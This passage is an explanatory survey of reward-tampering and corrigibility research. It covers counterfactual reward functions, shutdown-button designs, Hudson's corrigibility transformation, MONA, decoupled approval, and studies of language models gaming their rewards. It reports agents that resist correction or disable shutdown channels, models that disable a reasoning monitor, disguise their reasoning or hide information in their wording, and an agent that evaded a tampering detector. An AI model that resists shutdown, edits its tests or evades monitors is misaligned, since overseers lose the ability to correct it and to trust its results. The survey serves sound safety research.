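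Everitt and Hutter handle this the same way as tampering with the estimator, by having the agent plan as though it will always use its current model. They conclude that the agent then has no instrumental goal to influence later models, provided the reward function is fixed and the models affect the world only through the agent's actions.

A belief state contains no information beyond what is in the full history, but it is shorter and includes everything the agent uses to plan. Designers can combine either remedy with a counterfactual reward function, which gives R(O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ, Aₜ; Θ̃ₜ) or R(Bₜ; Θ̃ₜ). In the second case, the counterfactual user has to set a reward function for the agent's beliefs instead of for rocks and diamonds. If π_safe waits beside the user, the user has only corrected the function for the beliefs of a waiting robot, but the function then has to assign rewards to the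 beliefs of a robot that is moving things around.

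## Does the agent accept corrections made in the real world?

Suppose the robot in the gridworld digs up an old laboratory report showing that the diamonds are toxic. The user reads it and changes the reward function to −1 for each diamond and +1 for each rock. Under π_safe, the robot would have waited beside the user and dug up nothing, so the user would still be rewarding diamonds. The robot sees the new settings, works out that they result from its own digging, and goes on bringing diamonds into the goal area.

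The agent's inference is correct, so a better model of the user would only make it surer that it should ignore this correction. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that an agent with a counterfactual reward function may ignore a real update if the user would not have made it under π_safe. A correction prompted by a newspaper article would have counted, because the article appears in both the actual history and the one under π_safe. If the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the user would have found out anyway, it values a diamond at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per step, so it still collects diamonds.

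The agent doesn't resist the new settings because they don't affect its reward, but this also means the user can't control the agent by changing them. If the user starts carrying diamonds out of the goal area or reaches for the power switch, the state Sₜ changes. This does affect the reward, so the agent may have a reason to interfere.

It is hard to let real corrections count without also letting the agent exploit them. If the new settings determined the robot's reward, the robot could increase that reward by forging a laboratory report. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any learning process that people can modify at run time to be riggable. They suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to modify.

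An agent that accepts correction is called corrigible. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed that such an agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, should not prevent or cause the press, and should build other agents only if they obey the button too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits these requirements to specified circumstances and drops the rule against causing a shutdown request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage one. By that standard, the robot does nothing wrong by showing the user the report, but it still fails because it ignores what the user does next.

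### Judging the future by the current reward function

Current-reward-function optimisation handles the correction differently. At time k, the agent maximises the expected value of:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

The agent always evaluates predicted future states with the current parameter, so flipping a tile adds nothing to the sum. If the user changes the function, the agent uses the new parameter the next time it chooses an action, so the robot in the example starts collecting rocks.

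An agent like this can undo its own work, for example by bringing rocks into the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds. Everitt and Hutter distinguish two versions of the agent by how they deal with this time-inconsistency (TI).

A "TI-considering" agent predicts that its later actions will serve whichever reward function is in place by then. It plans backwards from the end of the episode, working out the best last action for every state and every setting of the parameters, then the best action before that, back to the first. It therefore predicts that a changed function would lead it to act against its current one. In the gridworld, where the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, the agent avoids both the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks. In the report example, it would do best to leave the report buried, because each rock it later brought in would count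 as −1 per step under its current function. Under the three assumptions behind Claim 5, the only goal this agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it.

A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as though it will keep using its current reward function for every later action. It simulates each policy, scores the resulting states with Θₖ and follows the best policy, without predicting any future reward parameters. In the gridworld, it doesn't avoid the user or touch the parameter tiles. Because of a wall beside the starting tile, the shortest route to the rocks crosses the user tile. The user corrects the reward function when the agent crosses that tile, and the agent then gathers diamonds.

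The TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, provided that the function is private and rewards are state-based. It doesn't need the third assumption, that the function reveals nothing about how the world works, because it plans as though it will never see later reward functions. But it has no reason to seek a correction. If the user tile were off the agent's path, the agent would bring in the rocks under the faulty function, and the user would never correct the function.

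Familiar learning algorithms may already be closer to one version or the other. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming the agent will make the best choice in the next state, even if someone is about to override that choice. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so the agent can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a correction for Sarsa that adds the difference in estimated value between the action the agent would have chosen and the one it was made to take. The agent then learns as if nobody had interrupted it.

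### Combining the two designs

The TI-ignoring agent accepts every correction but cannot prepare for one. For example, a robot's reward function might wrongly penalise diamonds today, and the user will fix it tomorrow whatever the robot does. A TI-ignoring robot might push the diamond into a corner today and be unable to retrieve it tomorrow. A robot with a counterfactual reward function can predict the correction, which would also happen under π_safe, and keep the diamond within reach.

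| Design | Plans for a correction it foresees | Tries to prevent it | Follows it once the user makes it | What it does about the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Leaves it buried |
| TI-ignoring | No | No | Yes | Switches to rocks when the user does |
| Counterfactual | Yes, if it would also happen under π_safe | No | Only as evidence about what would have happened under π_safe | Keeps collecting diamonds |

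Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that uses a counterfactual reward function, or direct learning, but is TI-ignoring about its learning process, so it doesn't resist if the user replaces that process. If the counterfactual function starts to cause problems, the user can install a process that always returns the current implemented function. The agent then becomes an ordinary TI-ignoring agent. In the example, the user would see the robot ignore the new settings and then make this replacement, and the robot would switch to rocks.

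The proposal takes up one paragraph of the paper, with no pseudo-code or experiment. It requires the user to notice the problem and realise that changing the reward parameters again won't help. The learning process also has to be private in the same sense as the reward function. If installing a new learning process meant halting the robot for an hour, the robot could foresee the lost hour and would have a reason to avoid the halt, even though it is indifferent to the change itself.

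### Following a real button press

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the causal counterfactual for people who want control in the actual world. Suppose a button decides the robot's goal. If the user presses it, the robot should maximise R₁, which rewards rocks, and otherwise R₀, which rewards diamonds. The designers attach a device that, on very rare occasions set by a quantum event, either presses the button itself (event Y₁) or blocks it from going down (event Y₀). The robot can neither observe nor influence the device, and only these rare cases count towards its reward. The value of a plan is:

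P(Y₁) × E[R₁ | Y₁] + P(Y₀) × E[R₀ | Y₀]

The probability that the user presses the button does not appear in this formula, so the robot gains nothing by raising or lowering it. It therefore has no reason to hide the report or forge one.

Suppose the user reads the report and presses the button. The robot sees that the button is down but can't tell whether the user or the device pressed it. It can rule out Y₀, in which the button stays up, so it can earn reward only in Y₁. It therefore maximises R₁ by collecting rocks. The device has almost certainly done nothing, and the user gets what they asked for.

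The formal version requires that the agent cannot change the probability of either event. Whatever the agent does, Y₁ must never be more probable than a press, and Y₀ must never be more probable than no press. The two probabilities must always add up to the same constant, c. Once a press is certain, Y₀ has probability 0 and Y₁ has probability c, so the agent maximises c × R₁. This leads to the same choices as maximising R₁, for any positive c.

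The drawback is that the agent prepares for things that will almost certainly not happen. Suppose Y₀ and Y₁ are equally likely and the user has announced that they will press the button tomorrow. The robot can spend today on preparations that would raise R₁ by 10 or on others that would raise R₀ by 11. It chooses the preparations for R₀, which would be useful only if the device blocks the user's press. Armstrong and O'Rourke estimate that an agent in this position would spend half its effort on the unlikely world. If the button jammed, the user might try to stop the robot by other means, so the robot also has a reason to prepare for the user's resistance. And if the robot found out that the device had done nothing, no outcome would have any value to it.

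Another of their methods gives the agent an extra reward when its goal changes from R to R′. This reward is V*(R) − (1 − ε)V(R′), where V*(R) is the most reward it could still have obtained under R, V(R′) is the reward it now expects under R′, and ε is a small number. If ε is 0, the agent loses nothing by the change and pursues R perfectly until then. But it would be just as willing to delete itself and hand control to another agent that maximised R forever. If ε is slightly positive, the agent benefits a little from doing well under R′, so it has a reason to keep the arrangement intact, but it may sometimes sacrifice R before the change.

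### When the agent's model is wrong

Direct learning looks better suited to the case of the toxic diamonds. The user's switch to rocks is evidence of what the user wants, even though the robot's digging led to it. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an agent uncertain about a person's wishes can have a reason to let that person turn it off, because the person's decision suggests that being off is better. The agent may still ignore an order if it thinks it knows better. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over whether this is a strength or a flaw.

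The case for calling it a feature rests on a theorem by Smitha Milli and colleagues. If the agent's beliefs about the person's wishes are correct, departing from orders does no harm on average. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when they are not. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.)

In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble worth 2 − 52θ. The gamble is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. One time in ten, the system's reward function contains a sign error that makes the gamble seem worth 2 + 52θ. A system with this error takes the gamble whatever the human advises, since the gamble always seems worth at least 2. In the 5% of cases where the error is present and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This lowers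 the average by 2.5, which is more than the other cases can make up, since no outcome is worth more than 2.

Carey then adds a shutdown instruction, which the human can give after the system has started the gamble but before the loss. The table compares several ways of making the system obey the instruction.

| Design | What the faulty system does | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
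| Free to decide whether to obey | Ignores the instruction | Negative |
| Hard-coded to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but with a way around the place where the human can give the instruction | Goes around it | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a system without the error | 0 |
| As above, with compensation for the reward lost by shutting down, where the way around costs a little | Shuts down | Positive |
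| The same compensation, where the way around gains a little | Goes around it | Negative |

In the last case, a system might gain a little by reusing the parts of its shutdown button. Compensation therefore works only if avoiding the button happens to leave the system worse off.

Milli and colleagues suggested a safeguard in which the system obeys every order for a trial period, and continues to obey permanently if its model fails to predict the orders accurately. Carey describes an error that this test would miss. Suppose the system can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one when it acts for itself. During the trial, the human repeatedly orders the good action. The system registers these as orders for the single action it recognises, predicts them perfectly and passes. If the good action was shutting down, the system is then free to ignore shutdown orders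 permanently.

A counterfactual reward function also relies on a model of the user, so similar errors could affect it. A direct learner with a good model should accept the user's switch to rocks, whereas the counterfactual agent ignores it even if its model is perfect. Carey recommends a small shutdown module whose code people can check rigorously and which works even when the rest of the system is wrong. The system would have to have no incentive to remove this module and a slight incentive to keep it. *The Veto Variable* accepts the point and says its case for deference holds only for agents that have well-calibrated uncertainty about their goal and treat human interventions as reasonably rational.

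### Scoring actions as if the agent rejected updates

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that an agent maximising the discounted sum of a single reward function cannot meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every environment where it can shut down or rewrite its rewards. The paper proposes using several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after using the safety rewards to rule out certain actions.

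Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes another route, which like the counterfactual reward function scores the agent by a hypothetical. Designers first give the agent the option of rejecting any update to its goal at no cost. The agent then predicts how much reward each action would bring under its original goal if it rejected updates. It receives this prediction as an immediate reward for the action, whether or not it really rejects them, plus a small bonus for accepting. Finally, the agent becomes myopic, which means that it chooses each action only for the reward it gets at once. If i is 1 for an action that accepts updates and 0 for one that rejects them, the new reward is:

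R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ × i

Here Q(s, a₀) is the predicted total from taking the action in state s while rejecting updates, and δ is the bonus.

For example, an agent has to cross a tile that may order it to shut down, but it can first make a detour to press a button that disables the tile. Suppose the direct route is worth 20 if nothing stops the agent and the detour makes it worth 18. If the agent accepts shutdown, the tile stops it nine times out of ten, which reduces the value of the direct route to 2. With a bonus of 8, the rewards are:

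| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, reject shutdown | 20 | 20 |
| Detour to the button, reject shutdown | 18 | 18 |
| Detour to the button, accept shutdown | 18 | 26 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 2 | 28 |

Because the agent can reject a correction without penalty, it gains nothing by taking a detour to avoid one, and the bonus makes accepting better than rejecting. A myopic agent can still work towards a distant target because the prediction covers an action's long-term consequences.

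The robot with the laboratory report would also behave well under this scheme. It scores each action as though it would reject the user's update, so it expects no loss from letting the user read the report. When the update arrives, the robot accepts it and starts collecting rocks. A real update still changes the robot's goal because the hypothetical in this scheme is about how the agent would respond to an update, whereas Θ̃ depends on what the user would have chosen.

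Hudson proves that the transformation produces a corrigible goal from any original goal that doesn't intrinsically value the agent having one goal rather than another. If the agent's goal affects the world only through its actions, the agent also performs as well as before until someone sends an update. This condition is close to Everitt and Hutter's assumption of privacy. The result doesn't contradict the proof in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, because that proof concerns agents that can gain from rewriting their later rewards, and a myopic agent gives those rewards no weight.

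Hudson tested the method in a gridworld with two tiles that shut the agent down 90% of the time, only one of which was a channel the agent was supposed to obey. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown from the right channel in 89% of 64 training runs, about as often as the signal occurred. A standard agent did so in 6%. Agents that could not reject shutdown pushed a button to disable that channel in 62.5% of runs, which shows why forcing an agent to obey is not enough.

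In another experiment, agents collected fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that would make them collect only ripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted 95% to 98% of these updates, compared with about 5% for standard agents. Agents that could not reject the update mostly avoided the supervised fruit.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, while a second model monitored their reasoning and would shut them down if it caught them. When told to pass the tests without getting caught, the models disabled the monitor in 73% of cases. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. But the new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop may show little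 more than that they follow instructions. The models still cheated in 92% of cases. This is by design, because the transformation makes an agent accept correction but does not improve its original goal.

The guarantee would not cover Carey's last example. Hudson notes that the agent has no incentive to avoid an action that blocks updates without reducing its reward, so designers must make sure that disrupting the channel loses the agent at least a little reward. If the agent could gain a little by using the shutdown button for parts, the transformation would reward it for doing so.

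An agent that accepts corrections also depends on whoever can send them. Hudson warns that people could use the designated channel to turn an AI from a socially beneficial goal to one that serves a few private interests. If an intruder took over the channel and told the robot to collect something else, a transformed robot would comply, while a robot with a counterfactual reward function would comply only if it believed the intruder would also have taken over the channel under π_safe.

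## Can the idea be used to train neural networks?

The agents described so far choose actions by predicting the consequences and adding up the rewards. Because designers write down what these agents maximise, they can work out what the agents would gain by tampering. To make a language model, by contrast, developers first train a neural network to predict text, then adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. The finished model need not have reward as a goal.

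Everitt and Hutter say their analysis concerns only "outer alignment" (whether the training objective is right). It leaves out "inner alignment" (whether the trained model ends up pursuing that objective). They name practical, scalable algorithms as an important next step.

Ward and colleagues suggest representing a trained network in a causal influence diagram by treating its internal workings as the decision, since training would have produced different ones if people had rewarded different behaviour. If the diagram has no path from tampering to reward, training does not push the network towards tampering. The network could still tamper for other reasons, such as habits it picked up earlier.

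### A counterfactual reward in training

Policy gradient methods, a common type of reinforcement learning, update the network according to how well each episode went. With a counterfactual reward function, the update would be:

θ ← θ + α × [R(S₁; Θ̃₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θ̃ₘ)] × ∇ log π_θ(episode)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and α for a small step size. The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes the episode more likely, so high-scoring episodes gain probability at the expense of the others. The network doesn't need a causal model of the user, because the training software computes Θ̃.

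Coding tasks are a simple case. A model has to fix a bug, and it gets a reward of 1 if the program passes a set of tests. These tests are the implemented reward function, and the model may be able to edit them. If π_safe leaves the tests alone and nobody else would have changed them, Θ̃ is the original tests. Developers can keep a clean copy of the tests on another machine and run that copy on the finished program.

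Suppose honest attempts fix the bug 30% of the time, while edited tests always pass. If the reward comes from the tests in the model's workspace, editing them earns 1 and honest work averages 0.3, so training makes editing more common. If it comes from the clean copy, a program that is still broken earns 0, so training favours honest work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) protects the scoring of test tasks in a similar way, using a grader that runs outside the model's workspace and recomputes the expected results from hidden data.

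A model might also fix the bug and edit the tests in the same episode. The clean copy gives this the same score as fixing the bug alone, so on average training neither encourages nor discourages the edit.

A stored copy is simpler than the full construction because it never changes. If the developers would have found a mistake in the tests halfway through a long task, a counterfactual reward function would switch to the corrected tests, while the copy would keep the mistake. Neither prevents gaming, because a program written to recognise the tests and return the expected answers would still get full marks.

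Human feedback is harder to protect. Developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings. If they keep updating it with ratings of the main model's latest answers, those answers influence the later reward function. Developers could instead collect ratings only for answers from a fixed earlier model, much as Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2018. But the reward model would then have to score answers unlike those it was trained on, and further training could reinforce answers that it mistakenly scores too highly.

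In a fully simulated environment, designers could calculate Θ̃ directly by running π_safe with the same random numbers as the real episode. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) uses this kind of replay to work out which of an agent's decisions deserve credit. The method changes one decision, keeps the randomness the same and compares the outcomes. Designers can't replay a real person, so they would still need the assumptions about users discussed earlier.

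Two searches of the research archive arXiv found no deep reinforcement learning system (one that uses neural networks) trained on a counterfactual reward function, but a search this brief could have missed one. Other recent work uses counterfactuals for different purposes. *Look Back* (2026) uses counterfactual predictions to train agents with fewer real interactions, and *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises actions that leave an individual worse off than an alternative would have. The closest experiments on tampering change how the agent learns from feedback but don't use a counterfactual reward function.

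### Decoupled approval

*REALab* describes a 3D environment that DeepMind researchers built for studying tampering. The environment stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then unlocks a door to reach a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode.

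*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a two-part method in this environment. First, a supervisor rates each action, taking its long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval and has no reason to set up opportunities for later. Second, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

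For example, suppose the supervisor gives a reward of 1 for picking up an apple and 0 for pushing a block, but pushing the block adds 10 to the reward the agent reads. An agent that asks about the action it takes reads 1 for the apple and 10 for the block, so it learns to push the block. Now suppose the agent asks about a separately chosen action, and pushes the block half the time. It reads 1 or 11 when it asks about the apple, for an average of 6, and 0 or 10 when it asks about the block, for an average of 5. The apple's average is higher by 1 however often the agent pushes the block.

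In general, if δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true approval of action k in state s, and c is the error that tampering adds, the average reading is:

E[reading | k] = δ(s, k) + E[c]

The term E[c] is the same for every k because the agent chose its real action independently. Since the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, a bonus shared by all of them doesn't change the average policy gradient update.

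The table gives the results for the apple task. An episode counts as tampering if the stored and observed feedback ever differ by more than 10. The return is the average true reward per episode.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
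| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards that the blocks could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is how often tampering happens by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this rate. Most of the improvement over the standard agent came from using approval, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

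The tampering detector had caught every tampering episode by a different agent, but it failed on the agent trained against it. This agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

What an agent learns depends on more than the feedback it gets. Q-learning updates its estimates more often for actions that the agent asks about more often, so Uesato and colleagues added a correction to their Q-learning version. Without the correction, the tampering rate rose from 12% to 19%, even though the supervisor gave approval in the same way. A causal influence diagram of the objective would not show this difference.

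Most of these results come from only two training runs per agent, and each run of the approval-based agents took roughly 100 million steps. The approval also came from a network already trained on the true rewards. Human supervisors would have to judge the long-term effects of actions the agent never took, and would make mistakes.

Decoupled approval doesn't use a safe policy or predict what the user would otherwise have wanted. It assumes that tampering raises or lowers the feedback for every action equally. Flipping the rock parameter in the gridworld would break this assumption, because a supervisor who used the new setting would give more approval to pushing rocks but not to pushing diamonds. The agent would then learn to collect rocks. A counterfactual reward function would still use the parameter's setting from the history under π_safe.

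### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies a similar idea to language models. Like Hudson's agents, a model trained this way is myopic, so the later success of a trick does not reinforce the steps that prepared it. The model's immediate reward can still include an overseer's judgement of how useful a step will be later, which lets it learn to plan ahead in ways the overseer understands.

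In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a coding problem and then wrote a program. It earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, and another if the program passed them, so the model wrote part of its own reward function. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which made the second reward easier to earn. MONA used the same rewards, but the program's success did not reinforce the choice of tests. The resulting model scored lower on its own tests and higher on a separate, more thorough set.

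This result held across ten training runs of each method. The researchers had to start from a prompt telling the model to be a bad programmer, because it already did too well on these problems for training to show much improvement. They say the prompt probably affected what the model explored and learned.

A counterfactual reward function might score the program with tests that a fixed earlier model would have written for the same problem. The trained model would then gain nothing on the second step by writing easy tests, but it would also have no reason to write thorough ones. MONA instead keeps the model's own tests and removes the connection between the two steps.

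Unlike a counterfactual reward function, MONA leaves the implemented reward function in place and removes later rewards from the objective. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it can still have an incentive to control those of the current step. MONA therefore does not remove the incentive to take an action that both tampers with the reward function and immediately raises the reward. The agent may also gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is a good one.

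Another experiment, *Camera Dropbox*, involves input tampering. The agent has to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes and collect a second reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the data released with the original work. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the unwanted strategy in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0% and 99.9% with MONA. A counterfactual reward function alone would not stop the agent from blocking the camera.

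Whether MONA works depends on how the overseer decides its approval. In a loan experiment, a model rewrites an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then uses the rewritten text to accept or reject the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide clues about nationality in its choice of words. MONA did not teach this as long as the approval was based on judging the rewritten text.

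The hidden clues returned when the researchers had a frozen model make the loan decision and used the result as approval for the rewritten text. Like a safe policy, the frozen model was fixed, but it acted on what the trained model had just written, so the trained model could influence the decision through the tone of its summary. In a counterfactual reward function, by contrast, π_safe acts from the start of the episode, before the agent has changed anything.

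Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. It can prevent agents from discovering strategies that people don't understand, both good and bad. Their example of a good one is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. Poor approval can also leave an agent unable to do the task. Heath replaced the exact approval in *Camera Dropbox* with approval learned from examples. The best run showed no reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may have had too little training.

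### Filtering what the agent learns

Deep reinforcement learning has come closer to implementing the main rival of the counterfactual reward function, current-reward-function optimisation. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapts this rival to agents that learn from stored experience. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it, and scores both using the agent's current estimates of reward. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the method discards the experience.

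Experiments tested the filter in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs for each. One gridworld is a version of rocks and diamonds where a switch changes the observed reward for each rock from −1 to +10, although rocks are still worth −1 under the intended reward function. Standard agents learned to exploit the faulty rewards. Agents with the filter did about as well as agents trained on the intended rewards.

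In the same study, Opryshko and colleagues tested a simpler version that is closer to a counterfactual reward function. They removed the filter and scored the agent with a reward model that stayed fixed after its initial training. For the gridworlds, the initial data came from versions where the agent could not exploit the reward. For the robots, the data came from a policy that acted at random. Such a policy is fixed and unoptimised, as Everitt and Hutter require of a safe policy. The simpler method matched agents trained on the intended rewards in five of the seven tasks.

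The method failed where the reward model was wrong. In one gridworld, the agent returned to reward hacking and its true performance fell sharply. In one run with a four-legged robot, the model predicted a total reward far higher than the robot could earn, while the robot's actual performance collapsed. The agent couldn't change the reward model, but training still led it to exploit the model's errors.

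Like any reward function learned only from past data, the frozen model also ignores later corrections. The filtered version keeps learning, but from the experience it accepts rather than from a prediction of what would have happened under π_safe.

The filter also needs clean data to start with. In the task where the researchers tested it without any, it did no better than the standard agent. In a gridworld where a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato, the method worked only when its model of the environment tracked the real tomatoes. On the robot tasks, the extra calculations made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

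### Do language models tamper with their rewards?

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of gaming, beginning with flattery. In well under 1% of later tests, the models rewrote their own reward function, which they had never been directly trained to do. The researchers designed the tasks to make tampering possible, so the result shows that gaming can lead to tampering but not how often it does in normal use.

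Most reports on newer models combine tampering with other kinds of reward hacking. Thaman sorts exploits into six categories and counts an exploit as tampering only when the model changes the code or settings used to evaluate it. Copying an answer from a file left in the workspace belongs to another category because it leaves the evaluation unchanged. The share of runs with any exploit, which is an upper limit on the share with tampering, ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero across 13 models from 2025 or earlier.

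Thaman also compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but had much less reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of runs. This suggests that reinforcement learning increased exploitation, although other parts of the two models' training also differed.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every recent coding model tested on hard problems looked for an existing answer instead of working one out. The models could not change any files, so this is evidence of ordinary reward hacking rather than tampering.

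Reward hacking in training can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Thaman summarises 2025 research by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that a model which learned to exploit coding tasks could go on to deceive people and sabotage other work. A protected grader could help prevent this by not rewarding the exploits, if it recognised them.

Removing the reward for tampering may not be enough if a model already tends to look for loopholes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models gamed text versions of DeepMind's safety gridworlds without being trained on them. Further reinforcement learning did not fix the problem in models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, because they settled on rewarding strategies before finding the safe one. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive that training creates, but cannot guarantee that a model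 won't pursue reward hacks for other reasons.

A model's existing habits can also hide the effect of a reward. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still avoided open references to nationality and hid the information in its wording. The researchers think it did so because it tended not to mention nationality even before training.

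Restricting access can greatly reduce exploits even without changing how models learn. Thaman found that simple measures, such as hiding the grader's files, cut the overall exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or about 88%, without reducing success on the tasks. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.
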